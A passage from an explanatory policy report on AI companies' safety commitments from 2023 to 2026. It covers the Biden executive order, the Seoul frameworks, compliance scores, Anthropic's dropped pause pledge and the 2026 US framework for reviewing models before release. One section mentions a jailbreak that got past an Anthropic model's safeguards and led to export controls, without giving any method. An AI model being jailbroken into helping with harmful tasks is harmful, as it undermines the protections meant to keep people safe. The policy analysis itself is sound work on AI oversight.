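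An executive order can impose duties on a private company only if some statute gives the president that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950 that lets the president direct industrial production for national defense and demand information from companies for that purpose. Fortune (2023) described the result as a legally binding version of the companies' July promise to share information.

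The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, very large AI models. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the general threshold, so the reporting requirement applied mainly to models companies were still planning or training.

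A company above the threshold had to tell the government about

- its training plans, and how it protected the training process from interference
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of relevant red-team tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

These duties correspond to parts of the first three commitments, but they only require companies to report. The order did not require companies to conduct red-team tests, only to share the results of any they ran. It also set no minimum level of security for model weights, so a company with weak protections could comply by describing them accurately. Of the eight promises, only information sharing became compulsory in something like its original form, and that duty covered sharing with the government but not with other companies.

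Five commitments stayed entirely voluntary for the companies: rewarding people who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, publishing reports, researching societal risks, and helping address society's greatest challenges. The order asked the Commerce Department for guidance on marking content but did not require AI developers to use it. The order went beyond the commitments in one way, by requiring owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power.

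The 90 days ended on January 28, 2024, and the next day the White House announced that the Commerce Department was using the Defense Production Act to compel reports. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. The order lasted almost 15 months, and the reporting duty just under 12.

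The reporting duty was legally binding while it lasted. Under the Defense Production Act, anyone who willfully withholds required information can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a large AI company, though prison might concern its executives. The reports went to the government, not the public, so outsiders have little basis for judging how well companies complied or what officials learned.

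Biden's supporters could fairly say that the order turned a promise into law within about six months, far faster than Congress or ordinary rulemaking could have. But it was easy to undo. The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, and Trump could do so with just a signature. If the Commerce Department had finished its regulation, the new administration would generally have had to go through notice and comment again to withdraw it, and repealing a statute would have required a vote in Congress. The law firm Mintz (2023) noted when Biden signed the order that it acknowledged the need for further legislation, but Congress passed none to replace it.

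Revoking the compulsory order did not cancel the voluntary 2023 commitments, as Wang and colleagues point out, but the clause on duration makes it slightly uncertain whether all of them remain in effect, even on paper. If the order counted as regulation on information sharing, that part of the commitments may have ended when the reporting duty began, and the text has no provision for restoring it.

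### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies for a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The next summit took place in Seoul. On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments).

Nine of the companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. In 2023, the White House had dealt with companies based in the United States or closely tied to the US market, and had not tried to get a Chinese company to sign.

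The signatories reaffirmed all eight subjects of the 2023 commitments, from red-teaming to helping address society's greatest challenges, as current best practice. Their definition of a frontier model was broader than the White House's July 2023 definition because it included models that match the most advanced ones, not only those that exceed them.

The main new promise was to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, which France was to host. That summit took place in Paris in February 2025, so companies had about nine months. The framework had to set out a procedure with four main steps:

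1. The company assesses the severe risks a model could pose, before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. It defines thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them, and checks how close the model is to crossing them.
3. It explains which safeguards would keep the risks below the thresholds, for instance changes to the model's behavior or better security for its weights.
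4. It explains what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk back down, the company must not develop or deploy the model at all.

For example, a company worried about biological weapons might decide that a model crosses its risk threshold if it could guide someone without expert training through making a dangerous virus. It would then test each new model for this ability. If a model had it, the company might train the model to refuse such requests and block users who kept trying. If people could still get around these safeguards, the company's promise would require it not to release the model, and possibly to stop developing it.

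The Seoul text filled the gap that Ee and O'Brien had found in the 2023 text, because test results now affected release decisions. It also asked most signatories to adopt a practice that was new to them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published policies of this type, Google only days before the summit, but the other companies generally had not. California and New York have since passed laws requiring some large developers to have safety frameworks.

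The weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. Governments may contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate". Sloan (2024) pointed out in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’* that the agreement set no specific thresholds, had no legal weight and did not cover competitors that had not signed. A company can choose a threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it soon. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain why in public, so a company whose model crosses a threshold could revise the threshold and publish its reasons.

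There is a case for letting companies set the thresholds. In May 2024 there was no agreed method for measuring how much a model helps someone build a weapon, so any threshold governments set in a hurry might have been arbitrary. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies and criticize the weakest. That comparison depends on disclosure, but the signatories allowed themselves to withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They promised to share more with trusted parties such as their home governments, again "as appropriate".

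Anyone could check in February 2025 whether a company had published a framework with thresholds, as the Seoul commitments called for. The most important point, whether a company would hold back a profitable model, is hard to test because outsiders can learn the answer only when a model crosses a threshold and they find out about it.

### The G7 code and the New Delhi summit

Other international texts of the period covered more companies and more subjects, but no regulator or court could enforce them. The G7 (the United States, Japan, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Italy) agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on October 30, 2023, the day Biden signed his executive order on AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima process, a series of talks that Japan started that year as the group's chair.

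The code has 11 points. Many resemble the White House commitments, including those on testing, public reports, security and marking AI-generated content. Others go further, for example by asking developers to adopt international technical standards and to protect personal data and intellectual property. Governments addressed the code to developers in general, and companies did not sign it as they had the White House text, so there was at first no list of participants who could be held to it.

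The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, added a reporting scheme in February 2025. Companies that choose to take part answer a standard questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organizations had done so by that spring, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The 2023 commitments had no common format for reporting, so companies' disclosures about them are hard to compare. However, the OECD does not audit the answers, and companies face no penalty for giving vague ones or leaving the scheme.

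The summits moved away from severe risks. The Seoul frameworks were due by the Paris summit, but its hosts put more emphasis on investment and wide access to AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, India announced voluntary commitments on two new subjects from leading developers, both international companies and Indian ones such as Sarvam AI. The companies would share anonymized, aggregated findings about how people use AI, to help governments better understand its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They would also improve how they test models in different languages and cultural settings.

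These requests were useful to India, where hundreds of millions of people might use AI in languages that developers have tested much less than English. Statistics on use could also help a labor ministry that has no data of its own. But the companies would choose which findings to share and which languages to test, and several already published research on how people used their products. The New Delhi commitments also left the Seoul thresholds unchanged, so each company still decides for itself which risks are intolerable.

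## Did the companies do what they promised?

It is too early to judge the Accord, because its first deadlines fall at the end of December 2026, but the promises of 2023 and 2024 are old enough to check. Wang and colleagues did the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments, scoring all 16 signatories on what they had made public by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average score was 52% overall and 17% on securing model weights.

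### How eight promises became a score

The researchers split the wording of each commitment into two to seven pieces and wrote a yes-or-no question, or indicator, for each piece, making 30 in all. They then read each company's policies, technical reports and blog posts, and used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed.

The researchers scored companies only on their own publications, not on press reports, leaks or outside analyses. For each indicator, a company got 1 point if its publications showed that it met the test and 0 if the evidence was weak or missing. When an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship model.

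A company's total score is its points divided by 30. The commitment on public reporting has seven indicators and the one on rewards for reporting flaws has two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. If every commitment had counted equally, the average score would have been 49%.

As part of the commitment on model weights, companies promised a "robust" insider-threat program. Wang and colleagues tested whether a company runs any insider-threat program for its models or AI services. They did not test whether the program was robust or how it compared with protections for the company's other intellectual property, which an outsider could hardly have checked.

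Anthropic got the point because its safety policy mentioned an insider risk program, though nobody tested whether the program would catch someone stealing model weights. The point was a third of the available score for weight security, where Anthropic got 67%, and it added 3.3 percentage points to the company's overall score of 80%. OpenAI got 0 because the researchers found nothing from it. Nvidia and Salesforce also got 0. They offer customers help against insider threats but did not clearly state that they protect their own AI this way.

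Palantir, a data-analysis company, also received full marks for weight security. The researchers gave it these marks by default because they believed it did not develop frontier models. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 23% in one place, with Palantir's marks included, and 17% in another, without them. Ten companies scored zero either way.

### Which promises and which companies scored well

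| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies without such models got the points by default |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do |
| Research societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real power |
| Share information on risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared nonpublic information with the government |
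| Test models for dangerous behavior | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company did enough to help citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 23% | 17% without Palantir's default points |

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites the study as showing that companies were most committed to measures such as watermarking. Half of the 16 companies had no models that produce sound or images, but the other eight averaged 84% on this commitment, which is still higher than the average for any other.

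The score for rewarding outsiders is probably too low. The companies promised either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for their AI systems or to include those systems in an existing bounty program. The researchers scored these as two separate indicators, so five companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta, got only half marks for doing one of them, as promised. If either method had earned full marks, the average would have been 50%. Half of the signatories still had no public evidence of keeping this promise, which was the easiest to check.

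The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed that September scored 45%. Apple signed in July 2024, only five months before Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, and scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

These are nearly the same finding, because the Forum's six members were the July group without Inflection, which scored 37%. Membership also earned points directly, since two of the 30 indicators concern sharing nonpublic information with other companies, but that explains less than 7 points of the gap. Both the July and September groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence. The researchers suspect that the commitments fit the July group's business better, which is plausible because the White House negotiated the text with those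 companies.

### What a low or a high score can mean

A company can score 0 without having broken a promise. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it did not show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish evidence, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing any and still score badly.

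Companies also have a good reason not to disclose how they protect model weights, since a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more. Their argument is convincing for basic facts, such as whether an insider-threat program exists. The average of 17% therefore shows that the public has little reason for confidence in the companies' security, though it doesn't establish that most of them left their weights unprotected.

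A company may also have done less than its score suggests, because the researchers took company statements at face value. In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, writing for *MIT Technology Review*, had instead asked the first seven signatories directly what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that she found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information, and that her findings largely agree with theirs. But her evidence also came mainly from the companies.

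High scores can overstate the effect of the promises, because companies got some points for things they would have done anyway. Every company got a point for describing what its models can do, which companies also do to sell them. Salesforce got its point for protecting children because of its role in a task force, and the researchers' source for that role dates from 2019, four years before Salesforce signed. OpenAI launched its bug bounty program in April 2023, three months before it promised to reward people who report flaws.

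To measure what the promises changed, researchers would need to score the same companies before and after they signed, and compare them with similar companies that did not sign. In an invented example, signatories met 10 of the 30 indicators before signing and 18 a year later, while similar companies that never signed went from 8 to 13. Since the companies that never signed also gained 5 indicators, the promise would explain at most about 3 of the 8 that the signatories gained.

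Even this comparison could mislead, because companies that already plan to do more on safety may be more willing to sign. Internal records, such as budgets or board minutes, might show whether a company started a program because of the commitments or had approved it months earlier. The 2023 commitments did not require companies to report on their follow-through in this way, but Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, stating what they did about each part and what they changed.

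### Who met the Seoul deadline?

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because the frontier safety frameworks were due before the Paris summit, which opened on February 10, 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows the companies' progress about a month later.

Ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's was only a draft, which it replaced with a full version that August. IBM had summarized its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing. Of the four companies that joined the commitments after the Seoul summit, Magic and Nvidia had frameworks, and the Chinese companies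 01.AI and MiniMax did not.

That brought the total to 12 of the 20 signatories, and it was still 12 in December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that all three Chinese signatories were among the eight that had failed to deliver. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, and the Seoul commitments set no penalty for failing to produce one.

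The publication dates are better evidence of a promise's effect than anything available for the 2023 commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, so they did not write those because of the promise. But more than half of the 12 frameworks appeared in 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February. That timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the deadline probably did make companies publish, though publishing a document is far easier than holding back a model.

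### What reviewers think of the frameworks

A company can publish its framework on time and still leave out much of what it promised. Nine days after the Paris summit opened, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported that most of the original signatories had not met every part of the Seoul promise. It named Meta, xAI and Mistral, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

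*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their risk management, so low scores are not surprising. One of the researchers helped design the model framework behind the criteria.

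A company that adopted the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. At least one company has already put each of these practices in writing, so its competitors cannot easily argue that they are impractical.

The frameworks are weakest in the parts that would let an outsider hold a company to its commitments. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate". Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict from these texts what a company will do, or to determine afterward whether it did what it promised. A regulator enforcing the frameworks as written would have the same difficulty.

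The most recent broad review is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework |
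| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The grades cover much more than whether companies kept their promises, including military work and how models perform on safety tests. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so they broke no promise made there by not having a framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes companies that release their models openly, because their customers can add their own safety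 controls.

The index is not fully independent of the earlier review. The institute's own experts graded the safety frameworks, but with indicators and evidence from SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues work. Both reviews rate Anthropic's framework the best and find that thresholds are seldom measurable.

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

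A company may have good reason to change its framework, such as learning that a test was useless or a threshold was badly placed. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific, but warned that outsiders cannot easily distinguish these from justified changes when a company does not explain what it changed and why. Anthropic explained its change, so its case is the easiest to examine.

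### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause alone

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety work falls behind.

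The promise would have required Anthropic to stop regardless of what anyone else did, even if a competitor was about to release a similar model with no safeguards.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version contains a safety roadmap, risk reports with provisions for outside review, recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, and whether it does so depends on its competitors.

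Anthropic's main argument was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others went on, the company said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

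This is the free-rider problem again. In Dawson and Segerson's example, a threatened tax made a firm willing to act alone, but Anthropic saw no law coming that would stop its competitors. It would have lost money and influence by pausing while the others carried on. On this account, a promise to pause unilaterally could not be expected to last long without regulation.

Many critics saw a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that some outsiders now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. Its reviewers worried that if every company may relax its rules when competitors do, they could all lower their standards together.

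The critics have the stronger argument about how much the promise was worth. A promise to pause alone matters only when competitors do not pause, and Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. If the promise lapses in that situation, it never offered much protection. Anthropic may still be right, however, that pausing alone would do little good, particularly if its competitors are close behind. It needed nobody's consent to withdraw the promise, but it announced the change openly, so customers and governments at least know that they can no longer rely on it.

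The new policy also fits poorly with the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. That promise makes no exception for a company whose competitors go ahead. But Anthropic explained its change publicly, as the Seoul text requires, so it can argue that it complied with the wording of the agreement. No court or regulator is responsible for deciding whether it did.

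Some of the same companies have since said they would pause together. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive would also support a pause. But the companies would pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, did so at the same time, on identical terms that everyone could verify. The proposals do not define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

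## What did the 60-day US deadline of June 2026 produce?

While AI companies were loosening their promises to pause, the US government began to intervene directly in the release of new models. The executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026 gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for developers to show them frontier models before release. The agencies met the deadline, but the White House showed the resulting testing framework only to companies it had invited. During the same 60 days, the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI held back its newest model at the government's request. These two interventions affected the companies more than anything known to be in the framework.

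### What the order asked for

The order followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". The delay reportedly came after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

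The rejected draft asked developers for up to 90 days of early access. Industry representatives argued that this would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Some wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30, so the companies had won their main concession before the official talks began. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quotes Sacks calling the change a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their models.

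The signed text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the agencies two tasks concerning new models. One was to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities, including hacking, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

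The other task was to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Through it, a developer could

- ask whether a model it is building is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a company gave the government the full 30 days and its partners another two weeks, the public would get the model about six weeks after the review began.

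The departments of the Treasury, War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) led the work. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, among others. According to BGR, the May draft left the commerce secretary out of these consultations. The omission was odd because Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was already testing models under agreements with several companies.

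The same section states that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is weaker than a ban on licensing because it concerns only what that section authorizes. Elsewhere, the order preserves agencies' powers under existing laws and gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. A developer therefore could not rely on the clause to stop an agency from requiring a license under another law. Ten days later, the Commerce Department took very similar action toward Anthropic.

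### The directive to Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive suspending all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

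The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Amazon had reported the jailbreak, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that if the government recalled every model with such a narrow weakness, new releases would nearly stop across the industry.

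The government published neither the directive nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can inform a company by private letter that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to American chip exporters about particular Chinese customers. It had never used one to cut off every foreigner from a product not previously under export controls.

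The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions within a month. In a letter seen by Reuters and reported by the German broadcaster DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that it did so after Anthropic agreed to measures that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks. A company that makes a promise to get restrictions lifted has a strong reason to keep it, since the government could presumably reimpose them. No comparable sanction backed the promises companies made to the White House in 2023.

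Anthropic says it spent weeks before Fable's launch testing the model's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organizations. It had already done voluntarily much of what the June order asked for, so the directive does not look like punishment for refusing to cooperate. Other developers could conclude that giving the government early access would not protect them from a ban, and that officials could impose one overnight.

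Anthropic may also be a special case. The Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling it out. But the confusion about standards affected the whole industry, because companies and officials had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify action. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a shared way of rating jailbreaks might have prevented the export controls.

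### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

Less than two weeks after the directive, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. The preview opened to around 20 companies on June 26, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The broad release followed 13 days later, on July 9. Chief executive Sam Altman said that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, as Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*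 Altman also called the process "very productive".

No law required OpenAI to wait, but Segerson and Miceli's threat model can explain why it might have done so. As an invented example, suppose a two-week delay costs a company 20 and a forced withdrawal costs it 200. If the company thinks refusing the request carries a 15% risk of forced withdrawal, refusing has an expected cost of 30, more than the 20 for the delay, so the company accepts the delay.

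This kind of threat is stronger than the prospect of a law because the administration can carry it out in an afternoon, without a vote in Congress. An order against one company also lets its competitors take its customers, whereas a law would burden them too.

### What the companies saw in August

On July 2, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that an announcement could come within a week. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines for advanced models and clarify who could use the models in the United States and abroad. But the talks continued for another month. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft.

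On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework had been complete by the August 1 deadline but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day, officials went through it with industry representatives at the White House. Gao (高, 2026), writing in Chinese for the business outlet Yicai, reported that more than ten companies were represented. One person told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed the framework.

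Journalists also differed on what the meeting decided. Nolan wrote that the companies agreed to the arrangement. In *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the text was final and that participants had raised the idea of a further event. The accounts could both be right if the companies accepted a text that officials still expected to revise. Neither journalist mentioned a signature.

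Most of what is known about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about the meeting. The table combines their descriptions in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) with the gaps that sources still described a month later in Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

| Subject | What participants described | What remained unclear |
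| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | What counts as state of the art, or as a national security risk |
| Review | Up to 30 days, on a model as close to release as possible | How a company should start the process |
| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the government | Which officials get access to a model |
| Security | Secure storage, detailed access logs and limited access for employees | How far the limits apply to the developer's own staff |
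| Trusted partners | Some organizations get early access | Which ones, and whether foreign governments qualify |
| Incidents | No process for reporting them publicly | Whether officials will add one |

The most basic problem is that it is unclear which models are covered. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model. That may be enough for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose best models would meet almost any definition, but it gives little help to a company whose model is slightly behind theirs.

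Nolan takes the limits on employees to mean that a company's own staff might lose some access to a model while the government reviews it. This could be important because companies often use unreleased models internally for months, which many proposals for regulation overlook. The limits would restrict some of that use, but only for about the last 30 days before release if companies submit models that are nearly finished.

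The government may also struggle to do the testing well. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $15 million, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the center needs $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plans, according to Axios. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review might be too short to identify risks and that major developers might decline to take part.

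### Why open-weight models were left out

The framework does not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. According to Axios, the framework expressly disclaims any restriction on such models once developers have released them. *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the companies the framework might include open models later. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open models, took part in the August meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. The timing suggests that Huang's views may have influenced the exemption, but does not prove it.

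Some observers told Nolan that the exemption could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval.

The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds. Anthropic could switch off Fable because the model ran on computers the company controlled, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A review before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one with the same abilities. A better argument for the exemption is that a voluntary American review would miss many of the open models that worry Washington most. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release theirs from China and have little reason to submit them, so the burden would fall mainly on their American competitors.

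### Is this licensing under another name?

In August, Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government had created a licensing system in all but name. He returned to the argument in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare.

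Conner concludes that the program is "voluntary" in name only. No single government step amounts to licensing, but together the steps let the administration determine what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The export controls on Anthropic showed what could happen to any developer, and OpenAI accepted limits on its own model two weeks later.

Commentators with different politics had reached similar conclusions. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order an involuntary licensing regime in practice. Three days later, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, the journalist Lee (2026) argued that OpenAI's case showed the government had a new policy for the whole industry and was not singling out Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor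 he expected the result to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

The administration rejects this description. When Axios reported on July 8 that OpenAI had received a "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted". The official said in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official also cited the June order as ruling out compulsory licensing, though the order's clause is narrower than that.

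The administration is right about the law, because a licensing system makes it illegal to release a model without permission, and no law barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Conner is more convincing about what a leading developer could realistically do. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that once the White House decides a model threatens national security, its developer has no room to refuse.

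Even so, "licensing" is in some ways the wrong word, because the leading developers had many of the burdens of a license without its protections. An ordinary licensing law sets out what applicants must do and usually lets them challenge a refusal, and a license gives its holder some security. The Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew the requirements for releasing a powerful model. Anthropic launched Fable after weeks of testing with the government and lost it anyway.

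However, both episodes happened before the agencies finished the framework, so they are better evidence of the pressure surrounding the talks than of the finished arrangement. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July, but it may have done so either willingly or out of fear. The clearest evidence that reviews are voluntary would be a company declining one, releasing a covered model and facing no consequences.

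Many critics accept that the government needs some power to stop dangerous models. Conner writes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to create a power to restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Without such limits, a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model, or delay a company's release to help a competitor. These abuses are hypothetical, but outsiders would have trouble detecting them under an unpublished framework. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

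### What follows from an unpublished text

The June order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. The framework was still not public, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). A White House official told Axios that the government had no need to "broadcast" a text to everyone just because it was unclassified.

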